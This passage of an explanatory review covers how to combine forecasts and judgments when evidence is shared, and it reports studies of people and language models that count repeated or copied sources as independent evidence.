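Forecasters may know which of their information is common knowledge, and an aggregator can use this by asking each of them to predict the others' answers. If the two teams of analysts from the earlier example start with an even prior, an analyst with a separate source who says 70% should expect each colleague to say 70% with a probability of 58% and 30% with a probability of 42%, an average of 53%. This assumes that the colleagues' sources are equally strong and could point either way. An analyst who knows that everyone has read the same credit-rating report should expect them all to say 70%. The extra question therefore distinguishes the two teams even though their forecasts are identical.

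This works only if the analysts know what they share. If each believes that nobody else has seen the rating report, they will all predict 53%, and the aggregator will wrongly conclude that they have separate sources.

In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll use such predictions to correct the average estimate of a quantity. Averaging gives shared information too much weight because it enters every forecast, while each person's private information enters only one. Their method, called pivoting, moves the average forecast F away from the average prediction of the others' forecasts, G:

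corrected estimate = F + k(F − G)

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Everyone in a large crowd sees the same ten flips, five of them heads, and each person also sees ten private flips, seven of them heads on average. If people weight all flips equally, the average forecast, F, is 60%. Each person expects the others' private flips to land heads at the rate he forecasts, so the average prediction of the others' forecasts, G, is halfway between the shared 50% and 60%, or 55%. The minimal pivot adds the 5-point gap between F and G to F once (k = 1), which gives 65%. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) proposes adding it twice (k = 2), that is, 3F − 2G, which gives exactly 70%.

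The neutral pivot is exact here because people give half the weight to private information. If they give it a share w of the weight, the right k in this model is 1/w. With four times as many private flips as shared ones, w is 0.8 and the average forecast is 66%. The neutral pivot then overshoots to 72.4%, while the minimal pivot gives 69.2%. The neutral pivot makes the larger correction, so it does better when private information has little weight.

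*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) summarizes experiments in which Palley and Soll asked online participants to estimate a coin's bias from public and private flips. Pivoting improved on the average by a small but statistically significant amount, and later methods have added small gains. Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the coin was close to fair and less when it nearly always landed on one side.

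Pivoting also corrects only the estimate and doesn't show how confident the group should be. F and G are equal when everyone has seen exactly the same flips, so the correction is zero, and they are also equal on average when people share nothing, not even a prior. Pivoting therefore treats the two groups alike, even though the second has far more evidence.

### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) applies the same idea to votes. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and its rule chooses the answer that is more common than people predicted.

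Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2017), in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*, repeat an example from that paper that shows why a majority can be wrong even in an unlimited crowd with separate evidence. In terms of defaults, suppose three quarters of a very large group of analysts put the probability of default at 75% and the rest put it at 25%. There are two ways this could have happened:

| | Half of comparable firms default | 70% of comparable firms default |
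|---|---|---|
| Analysts saying 75% if the firm will default | 75% | 96% |
| Analysts saying 75% if it will not | 25% | 75% |
| What the observed 75% implies | Default | No default |
| Average prediction of the share saying 75% | 56% | 88% |

In the second column, more than 75% of analysts would say 75% if the firm were failing, so a share of only 75% means the firm will survive. An aggregator that doesn't know the default rate can't tell from the forecasts which column applies. The analysts do know the rate, and their predictions of the share reveal it. The observed share of 75% is higher than predicted in the first column and lower in the second, so the surprisingly popular answer is correct in both.

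*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Prelec and his co-authors proved that their "surprisingly popular" rule always finds the right answer with infinitely many voters of the same kind. In many experiments with people, the majority has been wrong and the surprisingly popular answer right. But the proof assumes that voters have separate evidence, and the rule helps mainly when some minority has better information or the aggregator does not know the prior. If everyone has read the same misleading report and knows that everyone else has too, they will predict a unanimous vote and get one, so no answer will be more popular than predicted.

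Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models. They calculated the predictions from how often one model's answer accompanied another's on a large set of questions, rather than asking the models for them. This can be done without knowing the correct answers. They then simulated four models with accuracies of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% and independent errors, on 10,000 questions with two possible answers. Majority voting was right 85.1% of the time, compared with 79.9% for the surprisingly popular rule.

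With two possible answers, Ai and colleagues' version of the surprising popularity rule is a weighted vote in which a model loses weight if it often agrees with the others. When errors are independent, the models that agree most are the most accurate, so the rule gives the best model the least weight. Ai and colleagues therefore proposed an "inverse surprising popularity" rule, which gives more weight to models that often agree. It was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the best possible rule.

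For a group with shared grounds, this reversal is risky. Ai and colleagues also estimate each model's accuracy from agreement rates alone. If two models have accuracies x and y and independent errors, they agree on a two-answer question with probability xy + (1−x)(1−y), so with three models the three agreement rates determine the three accuracies (assuming none is below 50%). Now suppose all three are right 70% of the time, but two are copies and the third errs independently. The copies always agree with each other and agree with the third model 58% of the time. If all errors are assumed independent, the only accuracies that fit these rates are 100% for each copy and 58% for the third model.

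Real models fall between independence and copying. Ai and colleagues tested their methods on four models, including GPT-4o, and reported the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Inverse surprising popularity | Weights from estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the preferred of two answers (UltraFeedback) | 72.2 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 89.3 | 90.0 | 90.4 |
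| Predicting who will leave a maternal health programme (ARMMAN) | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| MMLU questions where at least two models gave the same wrong answer | 17.2 | 18.7 | 24.8 |

The gains on the full datasets are small, and on MMLU the best single model scored 91.0%, higher than any combination. The last row is the most relevant to shared grounds. Ai and colleagues chose those questions because the models had made the same mistake, so low scores are unsurprising. Their best method recovered some of the correct answers but still got three quarters of the questions wrong.

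### Limiting the worst case

An aggregator with no track record and no predictions can at least choose a rule that never does very badly. Arieli and colleagues measure a rule by its regret, which is how much worse its expected Brier score is, in the worst case, than the score of someone who knows all the experts' evidence and how it relates to the outcome. The regret depends on what the aggregator can assume about two experts.

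| Assumption | Rule | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always say 50% | 0.25 |
| One expert has all the other's evidence and perhaps more | Follow the more extreme forecast | At least 0.071 |
| One expert has all the other's evidence and perhaps more | Plain average | 0.0625 |
| One expert has all the other's evidence and perhaps more | Precision weighting | 0.0225 |
| Conditionally independent evidence | Use the average forecast as the prior | 0.0260 |

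With no assumption, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25, because the experts' evidence may be informative only when combined, as with the two houses of parliament. The other two assumptions are much more favourable, though no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.0225 under either.

The plain average does worst when one expert knows the outcome and the other knows nothing and says 50%, which puts the average 25 points from the truth. Precision weighting reduces this error by giving a forecast x the weight 1/[x(1−x)], so that forecasts near 0 or 1 count for more. When the forecasts are more than 40 points apart, it uses the square root of these weights. The rule for independent evidence applies Bayes' rule as if the prior were the average of the two forecasts.

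Algebra shows that the two rules are identical for forecasts up to 40 points apart. Arieli and colleagues give the example of rain forecasts for Tel Aviv, including 60% from Yahoo and 90% from the Weather Channel. Both rules combine these into 82%, while the average is 75%. The aggregator therefore does not need to know whether one forecaster has all the other's data or they have separate data. For two forecasts of 70%, both rules give 70%. This is correct if the forecasters share a report, but 14.5 points too low if their evidence is separate and the prior is even. The error adds only 0.012 to the expected Brier score, because separate forecasters often disagree, and the rule is then correct.

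Arieli and colleagues prove that as a group of experts with independent evidence of the same kind grows, the guaranteed regret approaches 0.25 again, so no rule does much better in the worst case than always forecasting 50%. Their proof extends the example of the two default rates into a chain of situations in which the same forecasts can occur with either outcome. Their formula puts the regret at no less than 0.16 for 10,000 experts, but its lower limit for 1,000 is almost zero, so the result matters only for enormous groups. The problem disappears if the aggregator knows the prior, because the prior and the independent forecasts together determine the right answer. Looking up how often such events happen may therefore help more than using a better formula.

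Later papers relax or refine these assumptions. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) shows how to compute nearly optimal rules efficiently for some restricted classes of situations, mainly with two independent experts. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) finds that earlier rules can perform poorly when the aggregator does not know the possible states of the world.

For estimates of quantities, engineers have a comparable method called covariance intersection, which Bara recommends considering when overlap is unknown. It assumes that the aggregator knows the size of each estimate's errors but not how they are correlated, and it sets the uncertainty high enough to cover any possible correlation. For a single number, the aggregator can then claim no more precision than the best individual estimate has. In Bara's revenue example, combining sixteen reports from separate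 memos gives a typical error of 22, but a cautious aggregator who didn't know the memos were separate would have to allow for 87, the typical error of a single report.

Covariance intersection helps more when the estimates are accurate about different things. Suppose one sensor locates a ship with an error variance of 1 from east to west and 100 from north to south, and a second sensor has these variances reversed. The method can combine their estimates into a position with a variance of about 2 in each direction, whatever the correlation between their errors. A newer version, overlapping covariance intersection, also uses partial knowledge of which errors the estimates share. Bara suggests that records of the reports' sources could supply that knowledge.

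## Can shared grounds be detected from the written reasons?

Unlike a probability, a written rationale often contains clues about the evidence behind it, such as the name of a document or a figure copied from one. But two rationales can sound alike without sharing evidence, and forecasters who use the same evidence may describe it differently.

For example, one analyst writes that a firm's interest cover has fallen below 1.5, and another writes that the firm can barely pay its lenders. Both took this from the same credit-rating report. A reader who compares only the wording will count two reasons to expect a default when there is only one.

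Forecasters with separate sources can also write almost the same rationale. Suppose two economists both write that inflation will fall because consumers are spending less. One has data on card payments, and the other has interviewed shopkeepers. A reader who merges their rationales as duplicates counts two pieces of evidence as one.

Arguments can differ in both wording and content and still depend on the same unstated premise or method. Before an election, one forecaster points to a candidate's lead in the north and another to her lead among pensioners. Both leads come from polls, and both forecasters assume that people who refuse to answer pollsters vote like those who answer. Suppose that a winning candidate always has both leads, while a losing candidate has them only if this assumption is wrong, which happens one time in five. If her chance of winning starts at 50%, either argument alone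 raises it to 83%. Two arguments with independent assumptions of this kind would raise it to 96%, but these two share one, so it stays at 83%.

### Comparing texts by similarity

Most automatic methods start by using a language model to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Programs usually compare two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which treats each list as an arrow. It is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A clustering program can then group texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, such as 0.8, and an aggregator can count each cluster as one reason. Setting the threshold too high puts paraphrases of the same reason in separate clusters, and setting it too low merges different reasons.

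Rationales about the same question will look similar because they share a subject. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, had a small language model answer each of 12,032 exam questions 128 times and divided the answers into groups of eight. The groups' reasoning on any one question had similarities between 0.88 and 0.99, so a threshold of 0.8 would have put all of it in one cluster. After they subtracted the question's average embedding, the similarities ranged from −0.68 to 0.64.

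Sakai and colleagues then let each group keep part of its vote and pass the rest to groups with similar reasoning. This method chose the right answer 42.2% of the time, compared with 40.7% for majority voting. But they attribute the whole gain to the rule that set how much of its vote each group kept, based on how well the group's eight answers agreed. The method also gives extra votes to similar reasoning, whereas avoiding double counting would require discounting it.

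In another version, which was right 41.9% of the time, a group kept more of its vote if its eight pieces of reasoning were varied. On 226 of the harder questions, either this version or the majority was right but not both, and this version was right on 187 of them. Variety in reasoning therefore seems to contain some useful information, but it is not quite a measure of separate reasons, because reasoning also varies when the answers disagree.

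### Matching arguments to key points

A program can also match each argument to a prepared list of possible reasons. For *From Arguments to Key Points*, Bar-Haim, Eden and colleagues (2020) asked a professional debater to write up to seven "key points" for each side of 28 controversial topics. The debater did not see the roughly 7,000 arguments that members of the public had written on these topics. Eight annotators then matched each argument to the key points. For 72.5% of the arguments, at least 60% of the annotators agreed on one or more key points. Another 4.7% matched none, and the annotators were too divided to classify the other 22.8%.

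The task was harder for programs. Bar-Haim and colleagues scored them by F1, which combines the proportion of a program's matches that are correct with the proportion of correct matches that it finds. A perfect program scores 1. A program that compared words scored 0.35, and one that compared embeddings from BERT, a language model of the time, scored 0.40. BERT reached 0.68 after training on labelled examples from other topics, and 0.73 with a better rule for choosing among the key points.

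The trained model's remaining errors resembled those that wording causes human readers to make. It wrongly matched an argument that women should be able to fight if they are strong enough with a key point that they should be able to serve in combat if they choose to. The wording is similar, but one is about strength and the other about choice. The model also missed the link between an argument that the state should not subsidize journalism, because democracy depends on journalism, and a key point about government interference causing bias. Seeing that link requires the unstated assumption that a government that pays journalists can influence them.

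By 2025, researchers could give the task to a large language model with written instructions. Under the prompt in *ArgCMV* (2025), the model is to count a key point as present if the argument clearly expresses its main idea, "even if reworded". Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, found that such a model could group arguments better than the human labels researchers had been using to score programs. They tested the labels for three topics in an extended version of the 2020 dataset. New annotators judged that only 68% of the arguments filed under a key point expressed its reasoning, compared with 86% for groups made by a language model with no special training. The annotators also judged that nearly half of the human-written key points repeated others. On one topic, they confirmed only a third of the "unmatched" labels and found a suitable key point for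 the other arguments. The test was small, with one annotator judging the groups for each topic, but it suggests that the older scores partly measured agreement with mistaken labels.

Better matching of this kind still would not identify shared evidence. In one of Shi and Cocarascu's examples, an annotator grouped three key points about childhood vaccination (that it works, that it protects others and that it stops diseases spreading) under "saves lives". This is reasonable in a summary of public opinion, but merging the points would lose information that someone forecasting next winter's measles cases needs. The forecaster has to know both how well the vaccine protects the children who receive it and how much it reduces transmission, and different studies may answer the two questions.

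Matching can also make one source look like strong support. In the 2020 dataset, 61 arguments for banning homeschooling include the point that ordinary schools develop social skills. The count would be the same whether these arguments reflected the experience of 61 families or one newspaper article that 61 people had read.

### When wording and sources conflict

Bara tested clustering by similarity in an experiment that varied wording and sources separately. He used 200 invented companies, with four memos about each. The language model's four reports on a company came either all from one memo or each from a different memo. The wording of the four rationales was either similar or different, which gave four conditions:

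| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Four reports from one memo | Wording correctly suggests one source | Wording wrongly suggests several sources |
| Four reports from four memos | Wording wrongly suggests one source | Wording correctly suggests several sources |

In a pilot, Bara asked the model to write in different styles, but this also changed how accurately it read the memos. In the main experiment, the model therefore always received the same instructions. A program then replaced its rationale with stock text about adding up the revenue of three divisions, so the wording could not affect the estimates. The program used two sets of templates with different vocabulary and had no access to the model's estimate or original rationale.

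Changing the wording from similar to different raised the average number of clusters by 1.425. Changing the number of memos from one to four raised it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, whereas a method that recognized the sources would have found three more clusters. When all four reports came from one memo, different wording alone lowered the share of 95% intervals containing the true revenue by 12.5 percentage points, because the aggregator treated the reports as separate evidence.

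Bara had chosen the similarity threshold using 60 other companies. At that threshold, the program wrongly merged 62.2% of pairs of reports that came from different memos but had similar wording, and wrongly separated 84.6% of pairs that came from the same memo but had different wording. He then tried every threshold that could change the results, and the higher of the two error rates never fell below 84.6%.

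This is worse than guessing. An aggregator that tossed a coin for each company to decide whether to merge all its reports or keep them all apart would have an error rate of 50% on both measures. Both error rates are so high because they come from the conditions in which wording and sources conflict. In those conditions, reports from different memos looked more alike than reports from the same memo, so a threshold low enough to merge reports from the same memo also merged most reports from different memos.

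Bara calls the experiment a deliberately artificial stress test. It shows that this clustering method groups rationales by wording rather than by source when the two conflict, but not how often they conflict in real forecasts, which depends on how people write. Suppose that 70% of pairs of rationales from one source look alike, compared with 20% of pairs from separate sources. If half of all pairs share a source, a pair that looks alike has a 78% chance of sharing one. If only a tenth of all pairs share a source, the chance is 28%. In the experiment, similar wording was by design equally common with one memo and with four, so it contained no information about the sources.

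The templates also removed details that would help in practice. The model's original rationales could mention figures from the memo, and two reports with the same unusual figures probably come from the same memo. Shared mistakes are especially good evidence of a common source. If a firm has closed four factories and two analysts both write that it has closed seven, they probably got the number from the same place, even if their prose is very different, whereas two analysts who both write "four" may have counted for themselves. A program that compared the facts in the rationales could use such clues even if a program that compared overall similarity missed them.

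### Measuring overlap from lists of sources

Forecasters can also list their sources. A provenance record shows which observations, documents and earlier reports went into each judgment. Bara describes it as a graph with an arrow from each source to everything based on it. Anyone can then follow the arrows back from two reports to see whether they share a source.

Medical researchers already do something similar when they write an overview, which summarizes several systematic reviews. Each review in turn summarizes individual studies, and a study that appears in four reviews may count four times. Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, proposed measuring this overlap from a table with a row for each study and a column for each review. The same table works for analysts and their sources:

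| Source | Analyst A | Analyst B | Analyst C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-rating report | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Audited accounts | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Bank payment data | ✓ | | |
| Supplier interviews | | ✓ | |
| Industry statistics | | | ✓ |

Their measure, the corrected covered area, is

(N − r) / (rc − r)

where N is the number of ticks, r the number of sources and c the number of analysts. The top line counts the repeated uses of sources, and the bottom line is the number there would be if every analyst used every source. Here there are 8 ticks, 5 sources and 3 analysts, so the overlap is 3/10, or 30%. For the two original teams of analysts, the measure is 0% with three separate sources and 100% with one shared credit report.

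*Therapeutic strategies for idiopathic granulomatous mastitis*, an overview of treatments for a breast inflammation, covers six reviews that cite 97 different studies a total of 113 times. The overlap is 16/485, or 3.3%.

A low overall figure can hide complete duplication. Pieper and colleagues imagine four reviews, three of which cover the same five studies while the fourth covers fifty others. The corrected covered area for all four is only 6.1%. Calculating it for each pair reveals the duplication, because it is 100% for any two of the first three reviews and 0% for any pair that includes the fourth.

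The figure also depends on what counts as a source. In *Impact of matrix-construction assumptions on quantitative overlap assessment in overviews*, Bracchiglione, Meza and colleagues (2025) built the table for each of seven overviews in 16 defensible ways. For example, several papers about one trial could count as one source or as several. The highest and lowest results for the same overview differed by between 1.2 and 13.5 percentage points. Researchers usually call an overlap below 5% slight and one above 15% very high, so the choice of table can change how an overview's overlap is classified. Bracchiglione and colleagues describe these cut-offs as arbitrary and recommend reporting the pairwise figures too.

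The corrected covered area differs from the overlap ρ in the formula for the effective number of judgments. Suppose two analysts each use ten sources and share five of them. If every source is equally informative and all are conditionally independent, their log odds have a correlation of 5/10, so ρ is 0.5. But the table has 20 ticks and 15 sources, which gives a corrected covered area of 5/15, or 33%. The two measures can differ much more when some sources matter more than others. If the analysts share only the credit-rating report and each has nine other sources, the corrected covered area is about 5%, but ρ is close to 1 if both forecasts depend almost entirely on that report. An aggregator therefore also needs to know how much each source affected each forecast.

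Even in medicine, where reviews normally list their studies, many overviews of reviews do not mention overlap. Pieper and colleagues found that only 32 of 60 overviews from 2009 to 2011 mentioned it. Bracchiglione and colleagues found that 44% of 193 overviews from early 2023 did not.

### Tracing a belief back to its data

Citations can show how little evidence lies behind a widely held belief. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, contain abnormal amounts of β amyloid or related molecules. β amyloid is a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease. At least 200 journal articles had presented its role in inclusion body myositis as likely or established. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that discussed these molecules in the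 muscle disease and mapped the 675 citations they used to support their statements.

An algorithm similar to those used by internet search engines identified the ten most authoritative papers in this network. All ten supported the claim, but only four contained experimental data on it. All four came from the same laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other.

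Six other papers had data that weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The other seven patients each had at most five affected fibres, in samples that typically contain thousands. The four supportive papers nevertheless received 94% of the citations to experimental data, and the six critical papers received 6%. Two of the critical papers came from the same laboratory as the supportive ones, so the bias seems to have been against the findings rather than their authors.

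Most of the apparent support came from papers citing other papers that had no data on the claim. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting it, and 95% ran through four review articles by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold and supportive chains 777-fold. Tracing the citations back showed that the growing consensus rested on very few experiments, so the number of papers was a very poor guide to the amount of evidence. This does not prove the claim false, and four papers from one laboratory may still contain more than one experiment's worth of evidence.

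To find all this, Greenberg had to check what each paper said about the papers it cited, as well as its reference list. Three papers cited a study as confirming the claim, even though the study found none of the protein in three of its five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Other papers proposed hypotheses that later papers cited as established facts. *Micropublications* proposes a machine-readable format that would make such checks easier by linking each claim, rather than each paper, to the data behind it.

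### What a list of sources leaves out

Although a record can establish that two reports share a source, it can't establish that they share nothing, because forecasters with no source in common can still make the same mistake. Bara notes that different datasets can come from the same population, and that independent sensors can suffer from the same interference. In the election example, two polling firms may conduct separate interviews and still miss the same voters. Their source lists wouldn't overlap, but both polls would be wrong in the same direction.

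Forecasters may also leave out sources because they have forgotten where they first heard something, or because they want to seem independent, since independent evidence has more influence. Some have good reasons for secrecy, such as a journalist who wants to show that two reports come from different informants without naming either. Bara suggests that cryptography might let people commit to a hidden list of sources and then prove that it does not overlap with someone else's. This would not prove that the lists were complete. Even a complete, honest list is useful only if its readers take the overlap into account.

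Language models also draw on their training data, which they rarely list as a source. Suppose a developer gives two models different articles about an election, but both models learned from the same analysis of the candidates during training. Their forecasts may agree because of that analysis, although neither article mentions it. Two copies of one model share all their training, so the developer can at least add the model and its version to the table as a source. Two reports from the same model would then never appear entirely separate. For different models, these entries would not reveal the overlap unless the models' developers disclosed their training data.

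## Do people and language models discount repeated reasons?

People who combine reports may fail to discount repetition even when they can see the common source, an error economists call correlation neglect. Experimenters can measure it by showing people or language models exactly what several reports have in common and comparing the answers they give with the correct ones.

### Averages that repeat one number

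Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, paid participants, mostly students at the University of Bonn, to guess the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each made an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw A's estimate and the averages of A and B, A and C, and A and D. The averages are like newspaper stories that each combine the same press-agency report with the paper's own reporting.

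Both groups had the same information, because anyone who knows A's estimate can work out the others. In one round, the computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives B's estimate of 9, and the same step gives C's and D's. The best guess for both groups is the average of the four original estimates, 7.75. Someone who averages the four numbers on the screen gets 9.88, because this gives A's estimate a weight of 5/8 rather than 1/4. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second.

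Averaging the numbers on the screen doesn't make guesses consistently too high or too low, since A is as likely to be too high as too low. But it does make them less precise, as if people had averaged about 2.3 independent estimates instead of four. This is easy to miss in a single round. In the example, the true number was 10, so the people who made the mistake came closer to it than those who didn't. This difficulty may be why participants in a related market experiment learned little, even though they found out the true number after every round.

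Each group had 47 people, and another 94 played the same game for triple the money. Across the two versions, the groups' guesses differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds. At the original stakes, people who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less, almost half of what participants typically earned for accuracy. They had all passed a quiz on calculating such averages, so they knew how the numbers were calculated.

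Enke and Zimmermann score each guess from 0, for the correct answer, to 1, for simply averaging the numbers on the screen. The median score for people who saw the averages was 0.68, but scores clustered near 0 and near 1, so most people corrected for the repetition either almost completely or hardly at all. Those with better school grades and higher scores on an intelligence test tended to correct more. Tripling the money at stake made people take longer but did not improve their guesses.

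The size of the error also varied between versions of the game. The median score was 0.24 among 46 people who could study the instructions for as long as they liked, and 0.39 among 48 people in another slightly altered version, according to Enke and Zimmermann's online appendix. When people cluster at two extremes, a small change in the share at each extreme can move the median a long way, so the 0.68 is not a reliable estimate of how much people neglect repetition in general.

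Simplifying the game helped much more than paying for accuracy. The median score was 0 with only two computers and one average, and 0.25 with two computers and three intermediaries, although both versions required the same arithmetic. In another version, each person saw both the separate estimates and the averages, and the vast majority guessed correctly. Enke and Zimmermann conclude that people can do the calculation but often don't notice that they need to.

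### One expert in four articles

Real news rarely gives readers numbers they could disentangle. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) tested whether people discount repeated sources in ordinary text. Online participants read invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. Some read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and others read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one article on each side. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would improve.

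Compared with one article on each side, citing four experts raised agreement by 15 points, and citing one expert four times raised it by 13. The table shows the same comparison in three more experiments, each with 80 people per group. The figures in brackets are effect sizes, meaning the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings.

| Material | Four articles, four sources | Four articles, one source |
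|---|---|---|
| News about Japan's economy | +15 (0.74) | +13 (0.61) |
| Student essays about a Swedish tax | +12 (0.55) | +11 (0.50) |
| News about Japan's economy, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 (0.61) | +11 (0.51) |
| News about a bear on a school campus | +23 (0.95) | +4 (0.17) |

In the first three experiments, relying on one source instead of four reduced the increase by an average of 2 points, with a rough 95% interval of −1 to 5 points. The difference was not statistically significant in any of the three. People may therefore have discounted the repetition by as much as a third, but they did not discount all of it.

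Participants had noticed the repetition, since they could pick the cited sources out of a list far better than chance. Even those who made no mistakes on the list showed the same pattern. Asking about the sources first made little difference on average. But when Yousif and colleagues left out the highest and lowest fifth of the ratings in that experiment, they found a partial discount, and found it again when they repeated the experiment.

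In another experiment, Yousif and colleagues first asked 240 people whether articles that agree are more believable if they cite different sources or the same one. Half chose different sources, 33% saw no difference and 16% chose the same source. Those who chose different sources then read the articles about Japan. Four experts raised their agreement by 20 points, and one repeated expert raised it by 14. Yousif and colleagues count this as more evidence of the illusion because the gap was not statistically significant. But with only about 40 people in each group, the test could easily have missed a real discount, and 6 points out of 20 would be a fairly large one.

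### Is some of the neglect reasonable?

Yousif and colleagues concede that readers may have had a sensible reason to trust a repeated expert. Journalists choose whom to cite, so an expert cited by four journalists may be better than one cited by a single journalist. The student essays were meant to rule this out, since students cannot check an economist's claims. But readers could still suppose that the students all picked the most persuasive source.

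This can justify only part of what people did. Suppose the economy was as likely to improve as not, half of all experts are right 80% of the time, and the rest are right 50% of the time. Suppose also that journalists choose experts independently and are twice as likely to cite a good one as a bad one. An expert with one citation is then right 70% of the time, and an expert with four is right 78% of the time. With one article on each side, the probability of improvement is 50%. With four optimistic articles against one pessimistic article, it rises to 61% if the four cite the same expert and 93% if they cite different experts. On these assumptions, the repeated expert justifies about a quarter of the increase that four experts do, but participants gave the repeated expert almost the full increase.

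The articles about the bear show that people can discount repetition well. Some sets of articles quoted four students who had seen the bear, and others quoted the same student four times. People who read the same student's account four times were barely more convinced than people who read one article on each side. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know. Readers probably also discounted the repetition because anyone on the campus could have seen a bear, so it was somewhat suspicious that four reporters found only one witness. Finding only one source for an economic forecast would not raise the same doubt.

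### Copied news

News contains many copies for a reader to discount. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) found in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* that 18.9% of a sample of 200,000 English news articles had a near-copy at another outlet. Most of the near-copies came from news agencies, papers with the same owner or licensed content. The true share is probably higher, since the sample contained only about 28% of the collection.

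They then gave four older language models 80 false claims about invented people, so the models could not check the claims against anything they had learned. Each claim came with either one news report or several identical reports from different invented outlets, and the model had to answer "true" or "false". Some versions included a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story, and others included a table listing the same original source for each report. The figures are the percentages of false claims the models accepted.

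| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note | Three copies and the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6 | 71 | 74 | 42 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 82 | 88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 79 | 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 0 | 1 |

A model that counted three copies as one report would have the same percentage in every column. The two small models, Llama and phi4, accepted most of the claims they had rejected after one report when they were given three copies, and the note did not significantly change their answers. For the two Gemini models, the increase from one report to three copies was not statistically significant.

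Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake when it was given a note that the three reports shared a source. It accepted 64% of the claims when given one report, so it should have accepted about 64% when given three reports from the same source. It accepted none. It also rejected all the true claims about invented people in this condition. Metales and colleagues conclude that it treated the note as a warning instead of counting sources.

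Superficial features of the reports also mattered. Llama accepted 71% of the claims when three copies came from three outlets and none when they came from one outlet. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every claim that came with three differently worded reports, but only 36% when told in a note that the reports were rewrites of one story. The models therefore seem to have counted differently worded reports from different outlets as separate evidence, although nothing in the reports showed that the outlets had done their own reporting.

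### Two papers from one trial

Medical evidence is a harder test, because two papers on the same trial are rarely copies. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) used cases such as the migraine drug erenumab. The case started with the main report of a trial called STRIVE. A second paper reanalysed the STRIVE data, and a third reported a separate trial, ARISE. The second paper might add useful detail, but only the third provided an independent test of the drug.

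Krishna and colleagues asked language models two questions in separate conversations. In the first, they gave a model the main report and both later papers and asked which later paper was independent. In the second, they gave it the main report and one later paper and asked it to judge the evidence as a whole, including whether the later paper was independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 answered the first question correctly all 10 times for each of three drug treatments. But on the second question, it classified the paper from the same trial as independent corroboration all 15 times, five for each treatment. It handled literal repetition correctly. In all 45 attempts across a wider set of nine medical topics, it answered that exact repeats and control prompts containing no new information added no evidence. In some cases, two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Ministral-3-8B, also identified a shared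 trial and then overcounted it.

The fifteen answers are repeated runs of three cases, so they show that GPT-5.5 was consistent on those cases but not how often it makes the mistake elsewhere. The wording may also have been part of the problem, since a model could reasonably call a separate paper "independent" unless told that independence refers to trials. An additional test supports this explanation: when Krishna and colleagues stated the rule in the prompt, GPT-5.5 handled all 20 attempts on another case correctly.

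Another test added an instruction to group the papers by trial, with identifiers showing which papers belonged together. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 overcounted the same-trial paper in four of five attempts on two further cases. With the instruction, it never did, and it still gave credit to the separate trial every time. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B overcounted in all five attempts on both cases, with or without the instruction.

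### Counting each source once

A simpler and common instruction is to count each source once, but this discards any information added by separate readings of the same source. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) measured the resulting loss on a problem built to have an exact answer.

In Shao and colleagues' setup, two sources independently form a view on whether a hidden fact is true or false, and each then issues three reports. A source can be wrong about the fact, and a report can misstate its source's view. They varied these two kinds of error together so that each report was always right 65% of the time and only the overlap between reports from the same source changed.

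When the overlap is 0, the sources are never wrong and all the errors are in the reports. When it is 1, the reports never misstate their source and all the errors are in the sources. For an overlap of 0.3, a source is right 74.9% of the time and a report misstates it 19.9% of the time. If the fact is true, all three of a source's reports will say so with probability

0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

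The first term covers the case where the source is right and all three reports repeat it faithfully, and the second covers the case where the source is wrong and all three reports misstate it. If the fact is false, the probability of the same three reports is 0.135. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2.87, compared with 0.65/0.35, or 1.86, for a single report. On the log-odds scale, the three reports together are equivalent to 1.702 single reports.

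| Overlap | Weight of three agreeing reports | Probability they support, from 50% | Added Brier score from counting once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 86.5% | 0.044 |
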